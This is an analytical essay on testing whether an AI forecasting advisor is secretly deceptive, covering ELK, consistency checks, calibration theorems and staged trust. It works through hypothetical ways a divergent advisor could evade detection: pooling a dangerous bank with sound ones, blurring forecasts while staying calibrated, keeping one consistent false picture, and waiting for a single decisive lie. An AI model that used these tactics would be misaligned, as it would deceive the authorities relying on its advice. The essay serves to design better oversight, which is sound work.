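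Consistency checks might still make cheating take more computation than answering honestly. If testers choose situations at random, a bad reporter can't predict which other answers it will have to match, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. Christiano and colleagues reply that the computation needed to look consistent depends mostly on how complicated people's picture of the world is, while the computation needed to answer honestly depends on how complicated the AI's own picture is, because the reporter must translate it into terms people understand. For a sufficiently complicated AI, cheating could therefore take less computation. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still give honesty a large advantage. Combining consistency checks with a penalty on computation is among the approaches they find most promising.

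The argument seems less worrying for the grid advisor, which already has an estimate of 0.60 for an event people understand. The advisor can report that estimate without translating it, but would have to do extra work to lie consistently.

The Alignment Research Center, which produced the report, later offered prizes for better proposals. *ELK prize results* describes some that use additional tasks, such as predicting what people will say, to identify a reporter that has learned to simulate people. It also gives a counterexample in which the simulator is so scrambled that it does badly on those tasks and doesn't help anyone predict people, so the proposals can't distinguish it from an honest reporter. A test for signs of a false picture can therefore fail if the picture is hidden well enough.

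### Training can remove the contradictions and leave the lie

Suppliers have good reasons to train their models to be consistent, since contradictory forecasts are hard to use. But Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could "Goodhart" a consistency measure, or learn to score well without getting better at what the measure is supposed to track. They are concerned about accuracy, because their own program became more consistent on the rules it targeted without reliably forecasting better. A model could likewise become more consistent without becoming more honest.

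The grid advisor can remove its contradictions by raising the false 0.10 to 0.60 or by changing its other answers to match the 0.10. Either change reduces a penalty for inconsistency to zero. Scoring the linked answers for accuracy would favour the honest solution, raising the 0.10, but outcomes for automatically written questions are often unavailable. Yuan and colleagues, who were not studying deception, trained their reconciling model with a consistency penalty on both the original and the generated questions, but scored only the original ones for accuracy. An advisor trained in a similar way, whose important questions had not yet resolved, could learn to adjust the linked answers with little penalty.

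Even a simple repair to inconsistent answers can hide evidence. If the advisor gives a 0.10 probability of failure and a 0.40 probability of no failure, the smallest change that makes them add up to one gives 0.35 and 0.65. The new figures are consistent, but if the true probability of failure is 0.60, the repaired figure is still 25 percentage points too low.

Consistency training can also help a tester if it removes honest errors but not lies. The earlier calculation used o1-mini's failure rate and started from odds of 1 to 9 that an able advisor is divergent. The table adds two hypothetical results of training and the odds after the advisor passes a check.

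| Case | Honest advisor fails | Divergent advisor fails | Odds after a failure | Odds after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27% | 80% | 1 to 3 | 1 to 33 |
| Training removes only honest errors | 1% | 80% | 9 to 1 | 1 to 45 |
| Training also hides most lies | 1% | 5% | 5 to 9 | 1 to 9 |

In the last row, a failure is still stronger evidence than it was before training, but a divergent advisor fails only one time in twenty, so a pass barely changes the odds. An authority that saw only the falling rate of contradictions could not tell which of the last two rows described its situation, and might become more confident just as its test stopped working.

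Keeping some rules out of training and using them only for testing would help. Fluri and colleagues point out that people can train and test only on a finite number of rules, not on consistency in general. When they prompted models to obey one rule, the models did not reliably get better at obeying the others. A rule the supplier did not train on may therefore still expose a lie, though this could stop working if stronger models learn a more general kind of consistency.

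### Random and adversarial checks

Paleka and colleagues suggest two defences against a model that learns to satisfy the checks without improving. An adversarial AI system could write checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. Training could also use a random sample of rules for each question, which would make it easier to cover many rules. They expect that it would be difficult for a forecaster to satisfy a wide variety of checks without a consistent picture of the world.

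Consistency checks should work well against an advisor that makes up its false answers one at a time. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes, and twenty have more than a million, so the advisor can't prepare a separate false answer for every question someone might ask. Fluri and colleagues also found, in experiments with chess engines, that a determined search finds contradictions that random testing misses. They expect that contradictions in stronger models may become so rare that only such a search will find them, and say it is unclear whether anyone can find the important ones efficiently.

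Neither defence works against an advisor that answers from a complete and consistent false picture. Like an honest advisor, it doesn't have to prepare for each question, and its answers contain no contradictions for the adversary to find. Training against the adversary might even push an advisor from piecemeal lies towards a single false picture. For detection, it is therefore safer to use the adversary's checks only as tests and keep the results out of training.

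Besides contradictions, the authority could also have the adversary look for questions whose answers limit what the advisor can consistently report on Q and will be known before the decision. The question about a failure in the first region is one example. A coherent liar would have to answer such questions falsely, and the authority could score those answers before deciding. If no such question exists, the authority may have two equally consistent accounts of the grid, and its engineers will have to judge which better fits how similar systems have behaved.

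## How a strategic forecaster passes tests of calibration and accuracy

Outcomes can help us decide between two equally consistent accounts of the grid, but an advisor that knows people will score its forecasts can choose them to suit the test. Economists and statisticians have studied for almost thirty years how much a forecaster can exploit this.

### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster that says "30%" every morning because it rains on 30% of days has to know the climate, and it stops being calibrated if the climate changes. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run without knowing the climate, even if an adversary chooses the weather to make the forecasts look bad.

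Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that a forecaster can guarantee calibration without knowing how the events it forecasts are decided. The proof uses a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker", who decides each day whether it rains and may decide partly by chance. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's method, it could be calibrated by announcing the true chance of rain each day, so it has a good reply to every method. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers finite games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It implies that the forecaster also has a single strategy, usually a random one, that does as well as those replies without knowing the rainmaker's method. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the average gap between forecasts and frequencies down to 1/N, which means 1,000 days for a gap of 10 percentage points and 8,000 days for a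 gap of 5.

The forecaster must use some randomness. If it follows a fixed rule, an adversary who knows the rule can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so that every day with a low forecast is wet and every other day is dry. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) credits the statistician David Oakes with the argument that no fixed rule is calibrated on every sequence, and adds that very little randomness can be enough to avoid this problem. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 49% and 51%, the adversary cannot tell which side of 50% the forecast will fall on.

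Well-calibrated forecasts can still be nearly worthless. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day, and a forecaster that always gives a 50% chance of rain is as well calibrated as one that gets every day right.

### Why other tests fail too

An ignorant forecaster can also pass a very wide class of stricter tests, according to a series of results summarised in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013). These tests use only the forecasts actually made and what then happened. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities must also be likely to pass, whatever those probabilities are. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can be just as likely to pass any such test that ends by a fixed date. He and Wojciech Olszewski later extended this to tests with no fixed end date, provided that any failure shows up in finite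 time. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extended the result to tests that use an infinite record, except for some mathematically exotic ones that nobody could run.

The main argument resembles Hart's. However the world might work, an expert who knew how it worked could make forecasts that would pass. The minimax theorem then implies that a single randomized strategy is likely to pass however the world works.

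A ministry can't avoid the problem by demanding a low Brier score, because that test would be unfair. Suppose it rejects every advisor that scores above 0.20. If the events are as unpredictable as coin tosses, a perfectly informed advisor says 50% each time, scores 0.25 and fails. A low Brier score is evidence of knowledge only if the ministry has some idea of how predictable the events were.

Knowing something about the world in advance does not help the tester much either. Sandroni and Shmaya consider data in which the order of the outcomes carries no information, like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. They construct a test that an ignorant expert cannot be sure of passing, but it needs an infinite record. With any finite record, the ignorant expert can still pass.

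These theorems prove that a way of cheating exists without showing how to find it. Sandroni and Shmaya point out that the strategies may be complex, and other researchers have found a test that takes a lot of computation to cheat. No single strategy passes every fair test of this kind. But Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) prove in *A Nonmanipulable Test* that even if the tester picks a test at random and keeps the choice secret, an ignorant expert who knows how the tester makes the choice can still be likely to pass.

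### A test that an ignorant expert cannot be sure to pass

Olszewski and Sandroni avoid the impossibility result by having the tester, Alice, require a complete theory from the expert, Bob, before any data arrive. The theory must state the probability of the next event after every possible history, including those that never occur.

Alice fixes an infinite list of reference sequences, such as all those that contain only a finite number of rainy days. For each one, she marks every sequence that agrees with it up to some date. She chooses the dates late enough that the marked sequences have a tiny total probability under Bob's theory. She repeats this with smaller and smaller probabilities, and rejects the theory if the actual sequence is marked every time. If Bob's theory is true, this has probability zero. But if Bob picked his theory at random, there is a large set of possible sequences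 on which he is certain to fail.

"Large" is a technical term here and does not measure how likely such data are. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant expert will probably fail the test or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth, and they do not confidently recommend using the test. A complete theory also contains more than a million probabilities for only twenty yes-or-no events in a row.

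Still, the result suggests why it may help to ask for conditional forecasts in advance. An advisor that has already said what it would forecast with and without a recall has less freedom to adapt its answers later. A ministry can ask an AI system thousands of these questions, far more than a human expert would have the patience to answer.

Alice could instead offer a contract that only a real expert would accept. In the newest result of this kind, *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) show that this is impossible if expertise means already knowing the right probabilities, but can work if it means being able to find things out. Bob receives a fee, names the outcome he considers least likely, and pays a penalty if it occurs. Suppose two outcomes seem equally likely, the fee is $36 and the penalty is $80. An ignorant Bob expects to pay $40 in penalties, so he should refuse.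 An expert who can run a $5 pilot study that lowers the risk of naming the wrong outcome from 1/2 to 3/8 expects to pay $30 in penalties and $5 for the study, which leaves him $1 ahead. But an ignorant, confident Bob would still accept, and so would a knowledgeable Bob who meant to mislead Alice about something else.

### Comparing experts with one another

Much of the difficulty comes from judging a single expert in isolation. In *On comparison of expert*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) note that a tester who rejects her only expert must then rely on someone else or on her own untested intuition. They propose comparing two experts instead, to determine which is better informed.

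Their later paper does this with a simple formula. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, multiply together the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the products are F and G, the first forecaster's rank is

F / (F + G)

In one example, rain depends on a fair coin, and one forecaster always says 60% while the other always says 10%. The test multiplies the probabilities each forecaster gave to what actually happened. After ten days, five of them wet, the first forecaster's product is 0.6⁵ × 0.4⁵ and the second's is 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵. The first is about 135 times as large, so the first forecaster's rank, which is its share of the two products' sum, is 0.993. Both forecasters are wrong, and the test only shows which is less wrong. If one forecaster is correct and the two sets of forecasts differ enough, the test identifies the correct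 one with any desired confidence after a fixed number of rounds.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky also describe two earlier proposals. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that when one of two experts knows the truth, a comparison of this kind identifies that expert unless the other's forecasts are also close to the truth. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed cross-calibration, which checks calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. For example, the tester might count how often it rained on the days when one expert said 30% and the other said 90%. An expert who knows the true probabilities passes whatever the others do. When such an expert is present, an ignorant one can pass only in a set of worlds that is small in the same technical sense.

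Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove two limits on tests comparing forecasters: a test that never ranks the wrong forecaster higher must sometimes give no verdict, and no test always ranks the correct forecaster first whatever the others do. All these comparison methods also require someone else who knows the relevant facts.

### An informed advisor with an agenda

A strategically divergent advisor has the knowledge that the forecasters in these theorems only pretend to have, so it could pass any fair test by telling the truth. The ministry therefore needs to know how far such an advisor can depart from the truth and still pass.

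*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) explains how a strategic forecaster passes a calibration test. In the paper's model, an expert who knows the true probabilities makes a forecast in every round. A decision maker compares the past forecasts with the outcomes and tolerates a margin of error that shrinks as the record grows. While the expert passes, the decision maker believes each forecast and acts on it. When the expert fails, the decision maker ignores it, and the expert loses more than it could gain by cheating openly.

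Jain and Perchet prove that the expert can pass with any forecasts that blur the truthful ones but keep the averages right (a mean-preserving contraction), and with no others. The result assumes that the statistical behaviour of the process stays the same over time.

In one of their examples, each day's weather has an 80% chance of being the same as the day before. A truthful forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster can also pass by saying only 60% and 40%. It says 60% after two thirds of the wet days and one third of the dry ones, and 40% after the rest, so rain follows 60% of the "60%" forecasts and 40% of the "40%" forecasts. It can't pass by saying 100% and 0%, because rain follows only 80% of the "100%" forecasts. A calibration test therefore stops a forecaster from exaggerating what it knows but lets it conceal some of it.

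A blurred forecast may be far from what the expert believes. Jain and Perchet also describe a financial platform that knows each day whether the chance of a rising market is 5% or 95%. Vague forecasts keep users on its site longer, while precise ones help its reputation. For some weightings of these two aims, the platform's best forecasts that pass the test are 15% and 85%. It produces them by saying 85% on one ninth of the days when it believes 5%, and 15% on one ninth of the days when it believes 95%. On those days it tells users nearly the opposite of what it believes, yet the market rises on 85% of the days when it says 85%.

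An ignorant expert can also pass the tests, but it generally gains less because it can't tell the cases apart and so can't choose which ones to blur. The knowledge that makes an advisor worth consulting therefore also lets it gain more from this kind of deception.

### Seven questions and one dangerous bank

Suppose the ministry asks its advisor every quarter which of seven banks will run short of cash, and inspects any bank with a chance above 50%. The advisor knows that one bank has a 90% chance and the other six have a 20% chance each. It wants the ministry to leave the dangerous bank alone. The average of the seven probabilities is

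(0.9 + 6 × 0.2) / 7 = 0.3

so it can report 30% for every bank. Over many quarters, 30% of the banks given a 30% chance do run short, and the advisor is perfectly calibrated. The table compares this with other possible reports.

| Advisor's strategy | Dangerous bank | Six sound banks | Calibrated? | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 20% each | Yes | 0.15 |
| Lies about one bank only | 20% | 20% each | No, 30% of the "20%" events happen | 0.22 |
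| Pools it with two sound banks | 43% | 43% for two, 20% for four | Yes | 0.20 |
| Pools all seven | 30% | 30% each | Yes | 0.21 |

The calibration test detects the crude lie but misses both kinds of pooling. Pooling also gives a slightly better Brier score than the crude lie.

The advisor needs to pool the dangerous bank with enough sound ones to hide it. Two are enough if the ministry inspects banks with forecasts above 50%. Lowering the shared forecast to 30% takes six sound banks, and lowering it to 25% takes thirteen. If the ministry inspected every bank above 20%, no number of banks with a 20% chance would be enough. A lower inspection threshold therefore makes pooling harder, but it also leads to more unnecessary inspections.

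### Ways to expose the pooling

Pooling worsens the advisor's expected Brier score from 0.15 to 0.21, but the ministry doesn't know that 0.15 was possible. A score of 0.21 is still better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, and an honest advisor that couldn't tell the banks apart would also report 30% for each and score 0.21. Nobody could use outcomes alone to distinguish this honest advisor from the one hiding what it knows.

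The ministry needs a better forecaster for comparison, but not a perfect one. A forecaster that gave the dangerous bank 80% and the others 25% would have an expected score of about 0.154. By the same standards as in the earlier calculations, detecting the difference between 0.21 and 0.15 would take around 67 resolved forecasts, or nearly ten quarters.

Cross-calibration is much faster here because it uses only the cases where the forecasters disagree. Suppose that each quarter the comparison forecaster gives one bank a 90% chance of running short and the advisor gives it 30%. After five quarters, the ministry can count how many of those five banks ran short. The chance of four or more is 3% if the advisor was right and 92% if the other forecaster was. However, a comparison forecaster that hasn't seen the dangerous bank's confidential accounts may also say 30%, which leaves no disagreement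 to test.

The ministry can also test calibration separately at high stakes. If the dangerous bank is the only important one, the advisor's 30% forecasts at high stakes come true 90% of the time, and five resolved cases are again usually enough to show the error. At low stakes, its 30% forecasts come true 20% of the time, and it would take about 120 of them to show this much smaller error.

But if the ministry asks about several important banks, the advisor can pool a dangerous one with sound ones, so that its high-stakes forecasts are calibrated as well. The ministry could split the group further, for example by the size of each bank and its published debts. Each split gives the advisor fewer ways to pool banks, because it must keep the averages right within every subgroup. It can still pool banks that it can tell apart but the ministry can't. The ministry must also wait longer to collect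 enough resolved forecasts for smaller subgroups.

The ministry can also check how spread out the advisor's forecasts are, which doesn't require a better forecaster for comparison. On routine questions, an able advisor separates likely events from unlikely ones, so its forecasts vary widely. If its forecasts on important questions cluster around the average, it either knows less about those questions or is withholding something. The ministry could ask why it rates seven quite different banks alike.

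### Relying on the average of a long record

A decision maker who drops the calibration test and learns from experience instead can end up worse off. Jain and Perchet consider a decision maker who ignores the numbers in the forecasts and, after each type of forecast, takes the action that has worked best after that type in the past. Many standard learning algorithms work roughly this way.

In their example, an event has either a 20% or an 80% chance each day. During the first half of the game, the expert honestly says "low" and "high". In the second half, it swaps the labels. The event now follows "low" 80% of the time, but the decision maker uses the whole record, in which the frequency climbs only gradually from 20% towards 50%. After the frequency passes 25%, the decision maker changes its action, but the new action suits a chance between 25% and 50%, not the actual 80%. The expert averages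 about 2.5 per round, compared with 2 for the best strategy that passes the calibration test.

A long honest record makes this kind of decision maker slower to notice the change, and the expert exploits the delay. A CUSUM chart would be much harder to exploit because its statistic cannot fall below zero, however long the honest record. By the delay formula, a chart with an average run length of 1,000 takes about eight forecasts to detect a shift from 20% to 80%. Jain and Perchet leave open which tests would make honest forecasting the expert's best strategy.

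### A single decisive lie

An advisor that cares about one decision needs to lie only once, whereas pooling requires many questions and change detection requires several observations after the change. The electricity authority's advisor could answer honestly for years, report a 10% chance of serious failure for the national control system when it believes 60%, and never lie again. No calibration test or chart can detect the lie before the authority acts, because there is no outcome yet to compare with the false forecast.

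Even when the outcome arrives, it is only weak evidence. Suppose the authority starts with odds of 1 to 9 that its able advisor is divergent, and assumes that the advisor's forecast of a 10% chance of failure was correct if honest. A failure is six times as likely if the advisor was hiding a belief of 60%. This raises the odds to 2 to 3, so the advisor is still probably honest. On a CUSUM chart designed for this lie, S would rise by 1.8, about a quarter of the way to a threshold of 6.9.

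The advisor estimates a 40% chance that the system will work. If it does, the odds of divergence fall to about 1 to 20, and the authority would trust the advisor more because of a lie that happened to match the outcome.

The penalty in Jain and Perchet's model is a loss of influence over later decisions, so it doesn't deter an advisor that cares only about the current one. The authority must get its evidence before that decision, from linking questions or from other forecasters, or ensure that no single decision is decisive.

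### Raising the stakes in small steps

Economists usually suggest dealing with a partner of uncertain motives by starting with small decisions and raising the stakes gradually. A partner with bad intentions may then cheat early, while little is at stake. How slowly the stakes must rise depends on what the partner gains by waiting.

The hostile advisor in Sobel's model gains whatever the decision maker loses, and a small extension of that game gives a definite answer. Suppose the decision maker is almost sure the advisor is honest and believes it fully until a lie comes to light. After that it ignores the advisor, chooses one half, and loses a quarter of the stakes each time. If the present decision has stakes s and the next has stakes s′, lying now earns the advisor s and then s′/4. Telling the truth now and lying next time earns nothing now and then s′. The advisor therefore lies now if

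s + s′/4 > s′, which means s′ < (4/3) × s

The advisor does best to lie at the first step if the stakes always rise by less than a third, and at the last and largest decision if they always rise by more. To keep each increase below a third, an authority moving from a village to a national grid 100 times as important would need at least 17 increases.

An impatient advisor is easier to detect. If the supplier had a 10% chance of replacing the model before each step, and the advisor cared only about what it could achieve itself, the stakes could rise by up to 48% at a time, and 12 increases would be enough. But if the advisor expected its successor to share its aims, it might leave the lie to the successor.

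This hostile advisor lies early only because each truthful answer helps a decision maker it wants to harm. An advisor whose only aim is to get the national system installed loses nothing by giving a village good advice and gains nothing by misleading it, so it can answer honestly until the national decision, however slowly the stakes rise.

The calculation also assumes that one lie exposes the advisor. With forecasts, the authority would need several outcomes at each level before moving to the next. If detecting a moderate lie took 50 resolved forecasts, as in the earlier test at high stakes, 17 levels would take 850 forecasts.

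A related model shows a biased party waiting in this way. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2016), in *Optimal Delegation of Sequential Decisions*, study an informed manager who delegates a series of decisions to an employee who may be secretly biased. The employee makes decisions rather than giving advice, but has a similar reason to protect their reputation, because the manager stops sharing information with an employee who turns out to be biased. In the equilibria they describe, the manager delegates less important decisions first and saves the important ones for later. If the employee's reputation is poor at first and there are enough rounds, a biased employee begins by doing exactly what the manager wants, and only towards the end sometimes chooses what they prefer.

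In this model, small early decisions give the employee a reason to behave well for a time, because the prospect of more important decisions makes its reputation worth keeping. They do not reveal its true interests. The manager benefits from the good behaviour and would like to spread the decisions over as many rounds as possible. The greater the possible conflict of interest, the smaller the first decisions and the faster the later ones grow.

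Installing the system region by region would help the electricity authority most if the last step were no bigger than the others and each region kept its old control system ready. A false forecast about any region would then put only that region at risk. If engineers must switch the whole country over at once, the stakes jump at the end, however gradually they rose before, and an advisor that has waited for that decision can still tell its one lie.
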